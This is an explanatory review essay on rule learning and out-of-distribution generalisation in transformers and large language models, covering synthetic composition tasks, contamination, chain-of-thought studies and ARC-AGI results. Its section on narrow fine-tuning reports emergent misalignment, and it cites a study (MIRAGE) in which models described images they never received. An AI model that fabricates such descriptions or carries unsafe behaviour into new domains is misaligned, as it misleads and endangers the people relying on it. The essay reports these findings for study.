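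The inference assumes that the same rule applies at every step. The training procedure builds in this assumption by applying the same two-layer transformer four times in a row. Gray trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict the visible cells at all four steps directly from the first row. The forest did not reuse a rule across steps, and it was right on the hidden pattern less than 1 percent of the time.

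Gray compared three ways of training. In the *soft* version, the model's predicted probabilities become its next input, so the gradient flows back through all four steps. The *hard* version rounds the predictions to 0 or 1 before feeding them back in, and uses an approximate gradient. The third version predicts only one step.

| Rule | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of three cells, one of 8 entries hidden | soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 |
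| The same, for the six entries with no success in those runs | soft, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 |
| A rule on five cells, 8 of 32 entries hidden | soft | 10 of 10 |
| The same | hard | 1 of 10 |
| The same | single step | 0 of 10 |

For the XOR rule, a run counts as successful if it gets at least 70 percent of the hidden cases right. The comparison of training methods used the five-cell rule, which isn't a pure XOR, so the proofs about similarity don't apply to it. But single-step training did no better on that rule than always giving the most common hidden output, which is consistent with the solver's result. Hard training can also work, as it did in 10 of 60 runs on another three-cell rule, on entries that a vote of the three nearest neighbours gets wrong.

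All 13 failures in the longer XOR runs were on the patterns 000 and 111. Gray reports that some models settled on a consistent alternative rule for two of the patterns. If every cell is exactly 0 or 1, no alternative truth table fits, so these models may have used intermediate probabilities as a code that they could decode at the next step.

Indirect evidence helps only once the model predicts the visible cases well. On the XOR rule, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85 percent. Before that, errors caused by the hidden entry are hard to detect because the model makes so many others. Success also depends on how many entries are hidden. On the five-cell rule, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, and none did with 16.

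### Held-out pairs of operations

Gray's other benchmark withholds a combination of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63 from training. There are seven operations, including bitwise XOR, OR and AND, which form 49 ordered pairs. For example, the model might receive the numbers 13, 6, 18, 27 and 32. It has to find a first operation that combines 13 and 6 into an intermediate result, and a second that combines that result with 18 to give 27. Only XOR followed by OR fits, with 11 as the intermediate result. The model must then apply the second operation to 11 and 32, which gives 43, and write out the whole derivation.

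Training covered 48 pairs and the test used the remaining one. Across all 49 choices of held-out pair, the transformer averaged 41.8 percent accuracy, ranging from 9 to 73 percent. Kernel regression averaged 4.3 percent and nearest neighbours scored 0. The transformer's accuracy on pairs included in training was between 88 and 94 percent, so it had not fully separated the operations from the pairs in which they appeared. The training data contained enough information to do much better, since a program that estimated a table for each operation from the training chains and then tried every pair scored at least 99 percent on the seven held-out pairs for which Gray lists results. The transformer's accuracy on XOR followed by OR fell from 73 to 29 percent when it had to name only the operations, without writing out the intermediate results.

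### Fragments that behave alike

Real operations have regularities that a model can exploit. XOR, for example, gives the same result in either order. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, remove such regularities to study one particular way of filling in missing combinations. Their two-hop task maps three tokens to a fourth:

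t = f₂( f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃ ),

where f₁ and f₂ are random tables over a set of n tokens. The training data don't include the intermediate value f₁(x₁, x₂).

Suppose ABE and CDE both give Q in the training set. AB and CD may then be interchangeable. If so, a learner that has seen ABF give R can predict R for CDF. Chang and colleagues call two fragments *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the training set and the outputs agree in every shared context. The *k-coverage* of the training set is the set of all inputs reachable from training examples by exchanging k-equivalent fragments any number of times. They define pattern matching as generalisation within this coverage.

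Agreement in one shared context is weak evidence that two fragments are interchangeable. With 50 tokens, two random fragments have the same intermediate value with probability 1/50. If their values differ, they still give the same output in a given context with probability 1/50. The chance that the fragments are interchangeable is therefore only about 50 percent after one agreement, but about 98 percent after two.

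The experiments show this need for repeated evidence. With 5,000 training examples and 50 tokens, the 1-coverage included every test input whose two steps had both occurred in training, but a GPT-2 model needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right. With 10,000 examples, it learned test inputs sooner and more reliably if they stayed within the coverage for larger k. Its accuracy stayed at chance on inputs with a step that never occurred in training, which is unavoidable when the tables are random.

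### How many examples two hops need

Chang and colleagues prove that, for large n, a learner that generalises within the k-coverage gets every combination of familiar steps right with high probability once the number of random training examples N reaches about

n^c, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 2, they also prove that there are two-hop tasks on which substantially fewer examples are not enough.

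A rough calculation gives the same exponent:

1. There are n² fragments (x₁, x₂), so each occurs with about N/n² of the n possible contexts.
2. Two fragments therefore share about (N/n²)²/n = N²/n⁵ contexts on average. When this number is small, they share at least k contexts with a probability of order (N²/n⁵)ᵏ.
3. About n fragments lead to each intermediate value. To be linked to the others by exchanges, a fragment needs at least one partner among them, so n·(N²/n⁵)ᵏ must be at least about 1.
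4. Solving for N gives n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

For k = 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

To test this, Chang and colleagues measured how many examples a model needed to reach 99 percent accuracy as n grew. The exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for GPT-2 models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and 2.00 for a small Mamba model. All lie in the predicted range from 2 to 2.5, and the two larger GPT-2 models are close to the value for k = 2. This is fairly weak evidence for the prediction, since nobody measured k independently and n ranged only from about 50 to 200. The similar exponents across GPT-2 sizes are more informative, because they suggest that a larger network of the same kind still needs more data as n grows. A three-hop task had a higher exponent, 2.58.

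Exchanging fragments works badly when one input affects the output in two ways. In a variant of the task, x₂ feeds into both f₁ and f₂. Fragments with the same intermediate value are then interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. GPT-2 did not fully generalise on this variant even when trained on 50,000 of the about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. After 36,000 passes through the data, it reached 96 percent, but its internal vectors still depended on x₂ as well as on the intermediate value.

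Training the model to write the intermediate values reduced the exponent for three hops from 2.58 to 1.76. The same training improved accuracy on the variant but did not fully solve it, probably because the second step still has to combine the intermediate value with x₂.

### From a few tasks to all of them

Visible steps help even more when a model has to learn many tasks built from the same operations. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with T steps, each of which applies one of D operations, so there are D^T tasks in total. They prove that some learner can handle the whole family after training on

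D·ln(100·D·T)

tasks. With D = 15 and T = 7, this is about 139 tasks out of 171 million. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The training tasks are independent, uniformly random draws from the family, and the learner has unlimited examples of each.
- The learner sees the output of every step.
- At each step, it chooses from a finite set of candidates that includes the D true operations, and enough data would expose any wrong candidate.
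- Any two true operations at the same step produce distributions at least c apart in total variation.

The learner also needs worked examples of each new task to find out which operations the task uses. It needs 2·ln(100·T·m)/c² examples, where m is the number of training tasks, to identify all T operations with probability at least 98 percent.

With m = D·ln(100·D·T) training tasks, the chance that some operation never appears at some step is at most 1 percent. This is because a given operation is absent from a given step in all m tasks with probability (1 − 1/D)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−m/D), and there are D·T combinations of operation and step. Once the learner knows every operation at every step, a new task is a new selection of operations it already knows. Without visible steps, it would have to treat each of the D^T tasks as a separate item.

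Abedsoltan and colleagues used parity functions to test whether transformers can solve tasks left out of training. Each task has k secret positions in a string of d bits, and the answer is the XOR of the bits at those positions. The transformer reads worked examples of a task in its prompt, then answers for a new string. With a chain of thought, it writes the running XOR after each secret bit. For 15 bits and 7 secret positions, training on about 122 of the 6,435 possible tasks gave more than 95 percent accuracy on unseen ones. The number of training tasks needed hardly changed as k rose from 3 to 7. In a smaller version without a chain of thought, transformers did only slightly better than chance on unseen tasks, however many tasks they were trained on.

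Which tasks are left out matters more than how many. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed tasks from training in two ways, using 10 bits and 3 secret positions. When they left out every task that used both bit 4 and bit 6, accuracy on those tasks was still 96.2 percent. When they left out every task whose second secret position was bit 5, accuracy on those tasks fell to 45.6 percent, which is no better than chance. The theorem explains the difference, because leaving out the combination of bits 4 and 6 still lets every operation occur at every step, while leaving out bit 5 as the second position means that one operation never occurs at step two. The model had used bit 5 at other steps during training but could not apply this at step two.

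### New tasks outside the trained region

In the parity experiment, a typical new task rearranges operations from training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead study tasks from a region excluded from training. Each task is a ten-dimensional unit vector w. The prompt contains pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, and the model must predict y for a new x. In training, w always lies within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The tests use vectors in all directions, including almost exactly opposite the fixed one.

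Ten noiseless pairs are normally enough to determine w, so a prompt with 49 complete pairs contains enough information whether or not w is familiar. The model can still fail if it has learned to predict as though every task were a familiar one.

For φ below about 120 degrees, the models predicted well inside the trained region and worse outside it. Above that angle, they predicted about equally well everywhere. The threshold with noisy data rose to about 135 degrees. It did not depend on the number of layers or, more surprisingly, the number of dimensions.

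In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of a fixed direction covers about 94 percent of all directions, so the model extends its solution to only the remaining 6 percent. In three dimensions, where the threshold was similar, the region covers 75 percent. Training on half of the directions (φ = 90 degrees) was not enough for a general solution in either case.

The best possible predictor for the training distribution uses Bayes' rule and gives probability zero to every w outside the trained region, whatever the prompt shows. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained with φ of at least 45 degrees did better than this predictor on tasks nearly opposite the centre of the region. They also found that, with few examples in the prompt, models trained on narrow regions made smaller errors on tasks like those in training than ordinary least squares, which uses no prior over w.

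The number of different training tasks matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues varied the number from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the model did well only on those it had trained on. With many tasks from a narrow region, it did well on new tasks from the same region, and with many tasks from a wide region, it did well on tasks from anywhere in the task space.

These results cover only one kind of shift. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs x changed, or when test tasks were orthogonal to all training tasks. They suspect that the first failure came from too little variety in training.

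### Combining periodic sequences

Results are worse for rules that combine two repeating sequences. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat two lists of digits until both end together, and add them position by position modulo 10. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. In training, both list lengths (periods) were between 4 and 14, but never both between 8 and 11. The test used these missing pairs and pairs with at least one period outside the training range.

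| Model | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs | Periods outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 layers | 94.7% | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| FANformer, designed for periodic data | 89.5% | 41.7% | 19.4% |
| Mamba | 49.5% | 43.1% | 45.3% |
| RWKV, a recurrent model | 64.4% | 62.6% | 60.4% |

The transformer did not generalize to the missing combinations of periods, although each period occurred in training with other partners and the parity experiment suggested that this might be enough. Its training data did not show how to process each list separately. Finding the right digits at position t also requires the remainders of t after division by both periods, and RASP-L leaves out this kind of arithmetic on positions.

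Liu and colleagues discount the results for Mamba and RWKV because neither model learned the training data well. That is reasonable for judging which model has learned the rule, but what RWKV did learn carried over to new periods almost unchanged.

More layers helped. A seven-layer transformer got 57.2 percent on the missing pairs and 32.7 percent outside the range. Narrowing the range of periods and leaving out only two pairs had a similar effect on the missing pairs (56.5 percent) but no effect outside the range.

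Liu and colleagues also argue that transformers can't represent such rules, but their proof shows only that the relative positions from rotary encodings are not enough by themselves. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover the rest of the transformer, such as self-attention, and they didn't test models that write intermediate steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what small transformers learn from this kind of data than about what transformers can represent.

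### When data from a second rule hurt or help

Training on several rules at once can make each of them easier or harder to learn. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each number depends on the two before it:

qₜ = a₁·qₜ₋₁ + a₂·qₜ₋₂ (modulo 127).

The pair (a₁, a₂) is the rule, and there are 16,129 ways to choose the two starting numbers. The test sequences come from the same rules but share no pair of neighbouring numbers with any training sequence, apart from a possible overlap at one boundary.

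In one experiment, each sequence followed one of two rules, and the model had to work out which. The model learned the second rule when trained only on 30 percent of that rule's possible sequences, but adding just 5 percent of the first rule's sequences made it fail on the second. Adding a larger share of the other rule's sequences could help, however. The model failed on the first rule when trained only on 30 percent of that rule's sequences, but succeeded when the training set also contained 50 percent of the second rule's sequences.

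Chen and colleagues don't test an explanation. Part of the harm may arise because even a few sequences from another rule require the model to infer which rule applies. With enough data from both rules, it could learn to identify the rule and reuse the same modular arithmetic for each.

A two-layer transformer learned 10 rules when a tag named the rule at each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule. Without tags, larger models trained on all rules together learned three but not four. A four-layer model learned 10 rules without tags when training started with two rules and added another each time accuracy reached 95 percent.

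### Whether the model uses the intended recurrence

High accuracy on these sequences doesn't show which formula the model uses, because different formulas can agree on every valid sequence. Suppose each number is the sum of the previous three. The same must hold one step earlier, and combining the two equations gives

qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄.

This formula needs only two earlier numbers instead of three, but it can't predict the fourth number in a sequence because it uses the number four places back. Chen and colleagues found that transformers readily learned this formula and had trouble with the fourth number. Giving the first prediction 40 times as much weight in the loss led the model to use the original recurrence throughout, though it then learned the later positions more slowly.

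They identified the formulas by giving trained models sequences of independent random numbers, for which the candidate formulas give different results. With two-term rules and no tags, they put random numbers first and then a short stretch that followed one of the rules. The models continued that stretch correctly at least 98 percent of the time, so they were using the recent numbers, not recalling memorised sequences. Models with tags also passed a test of this kind, except when training had hidden a tenth of the numbers. In that case, half of the runs no longer consistently applied the recurrence to the last two numbers, even when all the numbers were visible.

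## Tests of rule-following in large pretrained language models

When Gray hid one entry of an XOR rule, that entry's label was certainly missing from training. Such certainty is rare with large pretrained models, because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text and on other data that they mostly don't publish. An input that looks new, or many near copies of it, may have been in the training set. Researchers call this problem contamination.

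Contamination can make a model that has memorised answers look as if it had learned a rule, but it rarely makes a model fail. Failures are therefore fairly easy to interpret, but a success is evidence of rule learning only if there is good reason to think the test was new to the model.

That argument can fail. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models answered questions about images they had not received. They described pictures that did not exist, yet some of their answers were correct. Just mentioning the dataset's name raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns from public training sets and leaked test questions.

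Researchers can invent material and check that a model does no better than chance on it before further training. They can also withhold cases from *fine-tuning*, a second round of training on a smaller dataset, or keep the test secret. None of these methods shows conclusively that a test falls outside the training distribution. For example, chance accuracy shows that a model doesn't know the answers, but the model may still know the kind of rule that produces them.

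### Leaving out a block of sums

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When the training set was a random 70 percent of these sums, the model got all the others right. They then withheld only a square block of 441 sums, those with both numbers from 40 to 60. Although the model was now trained on over 95 percent of all sums, it failed in the middle of the block and succeeded only near the edges. With a block of side 10 instead of 20, it made no errors.

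A model that had learned column addition could add two numbers without having seen neighbouring sums in training. Hu and colleagues found similar gaps in accuracy in four other tasks, including addition modulo 113 and a word problem about chickens and rabbits. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also showed gaps in addition. Their pretraining data presumably included many two-digit sums, so contamination can't explain their failures.

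Writing out the digit-by-digit steps changed which withheld sums GPT-2 got wrong. It now got 42 + 43 right but 47 + 48 wrong. The second sum needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the withheld block. Hu and colleagues conclude that even written steps don't teach the model a rule. But they also define rule-based reasoning as needing only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can easily cover. Column addition needs the sum of each pair of digits with and without a carry, which makes 200 facts. By that definition, the model came close to using a rule but lacked a few of the facts. It did not work them out from 4 + 4, as a person would have.

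They also tried giving models the rule directly. Each prompt contained a short Python program for addition, and the models learned to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on numbers of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1 percent of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40 percent when it wrote out ordinary steps instead. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95 percent on twelve-digit sums. The remaining errors were in simple operations, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one. Following a stated rule was much easier for these models than inferring one from examples. These models are several generations old, though, and the experiment is mainly useful today for its design.

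### Changing the task, the length or the format

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, varied three kinds of novelty separately. Their problems apply two operations in a row to a string of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

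Models trained from scratch on three of the four ordered pairs of operations were tested on the fourth, which applies two shifts in a row. All of their solutions were completely correct on the familiar pairs, but only 0.01 percent were on the new pair. There, the models always produced the right intermediate string but almost never the right final answer.

This result has limited generality because the experiment used only two operations. Leaving out "shift, then shift" means that every training problem that starts with a shift continues with the alphabet operation. A model that ignored the second instruction after a shift would fit all the training data and make exactly these errors. In the parity experiment of Abedsoltan and colleagues, leaving out one combination did little harm because each operation still appeared in many other combinations. In the two-operation experiment, the model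 quickly learned the missing kind of problem when it was added as only 0.015 percent of the data.

Another of their tests shows why it matters to check the intermediate steps. The two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because they still applied the operations in the order they had been trained on. Scoring only the final answers would have counted this as perfect generalisation.

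To test generalization to new lengths, Zhao and colleagues trained models on strings of exactly four letters. The models failed on strings of three and five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Zhou and colleagues' counting models also failed after training on a single length. To test changes in format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt, and insertions hurt performance most.

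Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that the test loss is at most the training loss, plus 2B times the total variation distance between training and test data, plus a term for sampling error, where B is the largest possible loss. If the test problems never occur in training, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any loss, so the theorem doesn't predict failure.

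Goedecke's main objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* are that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that the task is computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning models often abandon one approach and try another, but this task gives them no reason to do so. Goedecke also notes that people reason badly outside their own fields, and that the paper being criticized doesn't compare models with people.

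The objection about size is only partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They found similar trends after fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, both of which had given random answers on the task before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning a large model on the same narrow data leaves the second instruction just as uninformative. The lack of a human comparison matters less for rule learning than for claims about "real" reasoning, because the rule determines the right answer whatever people would do.

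The theory in Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, from November 2026, points the other way. Suppose a task takes T steps of k tokens each, and the model has trained only on single steps. They prove that

loss on the final answer ≤ (B·k / ln 2) × (sum of the average losses on the T steps).

If the most probable token at some position is wrong, the model gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss there is at least ln 2. A wrong step therefore has an average loss of at least (ln 2)/k over its k tokens, so a low average loss means that few steps go wrong. The final answer can go wrong only if some step does, and the resulting loss is at most B. With k = 1, B = 2.3 and 20 steps that each have an average loss of 0.001, the bound is about 0.07.

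The two papers are compatible because the theorem assumes that training examples for each step come from the same distribution as that step has in the full task, and Zhao and colleagues withheld one of the steps, a second shift after a first. When the distributions differ, Liang and colleagues add a discrepancy term for each step, which can be large enough to make the bound useless. In their experiments on a synthetic task and grade-school mathematics problems, training on chains of thought carried over to longer and new combinations of steps. Writing out the current state was crucial.

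Longer problems remain harder in some recent tests of pretrained models. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) studies models that plan routes on simple maps. All the models did worse on unfamiliar maps, especially when the start and the goal were farther apart than in training.

### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

A pretrained model can learn from examples in its prompt or from fine-tuning, and it can draw different conclusions from the same data depending on the method. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to compare the two methods. One dataset describes invented celebrities. For some of them, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of ...". The test gives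 the description and four names to choose from.

With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model chose the right name nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero, worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, which belonged to other celebrities. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was near chance, so it had probably not seen the answers in pretraining.

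The training loss helps to explain the failure. "A is B" logically implies "B is A", but next-token training does not enforce the implication. If a name always comes before its description in the training data, the loss never includes the model's prediction of the name after the description. The loss therefore does not determine how the model completes the reversed sentences, just as it does not determine the completion of bbaab.

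Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the facts had a realistic structure but the model could not already know them. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts indirectly supported the same conclusion, but learning from the prompt was still better overall. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in training.

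Another test used an invented procedure, an operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative, and left out some combinations of its rules. Examples in the prompt again led to better generalisation than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

Fine-tuning worked much better when Lampinen and colleagues first had a language model write out what followed from the training data. The model rephrased and reversed sentences, and drew inferences from several documents. Fine-tuning on these conclusions as well as the original text often did better than putting the original text in the prompt. The conclusions add no new information about the invented facts, but they state its implications explicitly, so fine-tuning trains on them directly. Lampinen and colleagues used one model from 2024 for all the main experiments and left newer reasoning models to future work.

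### Whether pretraining removes architectural limits

The failures of small transformers on longer inputs might disappear with enough pretraining. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* with ten tasks, in which the model had to find the symbol just before or after a given symbol, or copy a string forwards or backwards. C-RASP programs exist for six of the tasks, but not for copying strings with repeated symbols or finding the neighbour of a symbol's last occurrence.

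A pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on strings of up to 100 symbols, then tested on strings of 101 to 200. It kept perfect accuracy on the six tasks with programs and lost accuracy on the other four, as the theory predicts for models trained from scratch.

Veitsman and colleagues found a different pattern without fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a few worked examples and strings of up to 50 symbols. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although no C-RASP program can do this at every length. They were poor at finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, which a C-RASP program can do at every length. They were also better at finding the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it. The researchers traced this to attention heads that look up an earlier copy of the current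 token and pass on the token that followed it. Training on ordinary text apparently strengthens these heads more than heads that pass on the preceding token, and fine-tuning removed the difference.

In longer texts, the models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but again made occasional errors in scrambled Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Almost all of these errors began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the same paragraph, which makes copying by lookup ambiguous. In the scientific passages, the models could use meaning to help choose the next token.

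So pretraining strongly affects what a model does at ordinary lengths, but it did not remove the limit in the one model that Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned. They acknowledge that they did not analyse the pretraining data to estimate which lengths the models had already been trained on, and say it is an open question whether the limit matters for larger models trained on very long contexts. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how often current models make such errors.

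### Narrow fine-tuning and broad rules

Fine-tuning data also leave open how broad the learned rule should be. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. "Use the old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" both fit the training examples. A speculative explanation is that the broad rule is simpler for a model that has already learned a lot about the nineteenth century, since the narrow rule needs an exception for every other subject.

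The best-known form of this problem is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on unsafe advice in one domain, for example, produces undesirable behaviour in others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for each pair of domains, the rate of the behaviour in the second rises with the rate in the first along roughly the same line, once both rates are suitably rescaled. The slope is about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings, as long as fine-tuning changes the whole model. Different models therefore seem to share some of the bias that determines how broad a rule they adopt.

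Earlier training can change that bias. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes experiments with two rounds of fine-tuning, the second of which always used a particular prefix, such as a system prompt. If the first round had taught the model another task without any prefix, the behaviour from the second round spread more widely to other contexts. The second-round data did not cause this difference, so a developer can't tell from those data alone how far a behaviour will spread.

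### Inferring a new rule from a few examples

Most of the tests above apply one rule to new inputs. ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, has a different rule for every task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task as showing three coloured grids and the grid that each turns into. The test-taker must work out the transformation and apply it to another grid, and gets two attempts.

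Three examples can't determine a transformation, because many different rules fit them, as with green and grue. The designers rely on a shared bias that they call core knowledge, which children acquire early and which includes a sense of objects, basic geometry and small numbers. A high score therefore shows that a model tends to prefer the same rules as the designers.

The tasks in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, need more steps, and at least two ordinary people solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, and it treats any score below 5 percent as noise. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent.

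ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with small games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Each game has at least six levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier models scored below 1 percent in March 2026. Shortly afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, but scores then rose very quickly.

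| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for the standard setup.

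Between actions, a model in the standard setup keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 percent to the loss of its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2 percent in the standard one.

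Prior practice can't explain this gap, because both tests used the same model. The gap suggests that the model could usually infer a game's rules but often didn't write down enough to keep using them. The standard score therefore measures rule inference and note-taking together, while the adapted score comes closer to measuring inference alone.

### What preparation for the test could explain

Neither score measures how much the model had practised on similar tasks. The official results use test sets that ARC Prize does not publish, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. But the "semi-private" set used for commercial models has passed through the companies' servers, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk of leakage.

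A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the test. In one method outlined by the ARC Prize Foundation, a model writes new tasks in the same style and solves them, the developer checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning, and the process repeats. Millions of such tasks could include something similar to most test tasks. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colour codes of ARC tasks, but the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

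This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the training raised the score. A model prepared this way still has to infer each task's rule from its examples. The preparation supplies the bias, in the form of a stock of likely operations and ways to combine them. The theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues shows that such a stock can help a model solve very many new tasks when all tasks combine the same operations. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 could therefore come from recombining familiar operations, in which case it would be weaker evidence that the model can infer rules built from unfamiliar ones.

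Some of the tasks can be solved without pretraining. CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from random weights for each puzzle and searches for a short description of that puzzle alone. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks using only a preference for short descriptions and the assumptions about grids built into its architecture. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored only 4 percent, which is indistinguishable from noise.

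ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make the test harder to prepare for. They avoided resemblances to existing games, and they considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This limits what a model can carry over from one game to another, but training on many invented games could still teach useful habits, such as trying each control once before planning.

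In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. This efficiency is strong evidence against blind search, which uses many actions. But it could come from either a very good general ability to infer rules or extensive practice with similar games, since practice also reduces the need to explore.

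The model's notes provide more direct evidence. They record where objects are, how they interact and which actions to take in what order, in a shorthand that the model invented as it played. In a separate test, the model also had access to a programming tool. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what appeared on the screen. The program is an explicit hypothesis about the game's rules, so a researcher can run it on positions that the model never reached and see where it goes wrong.
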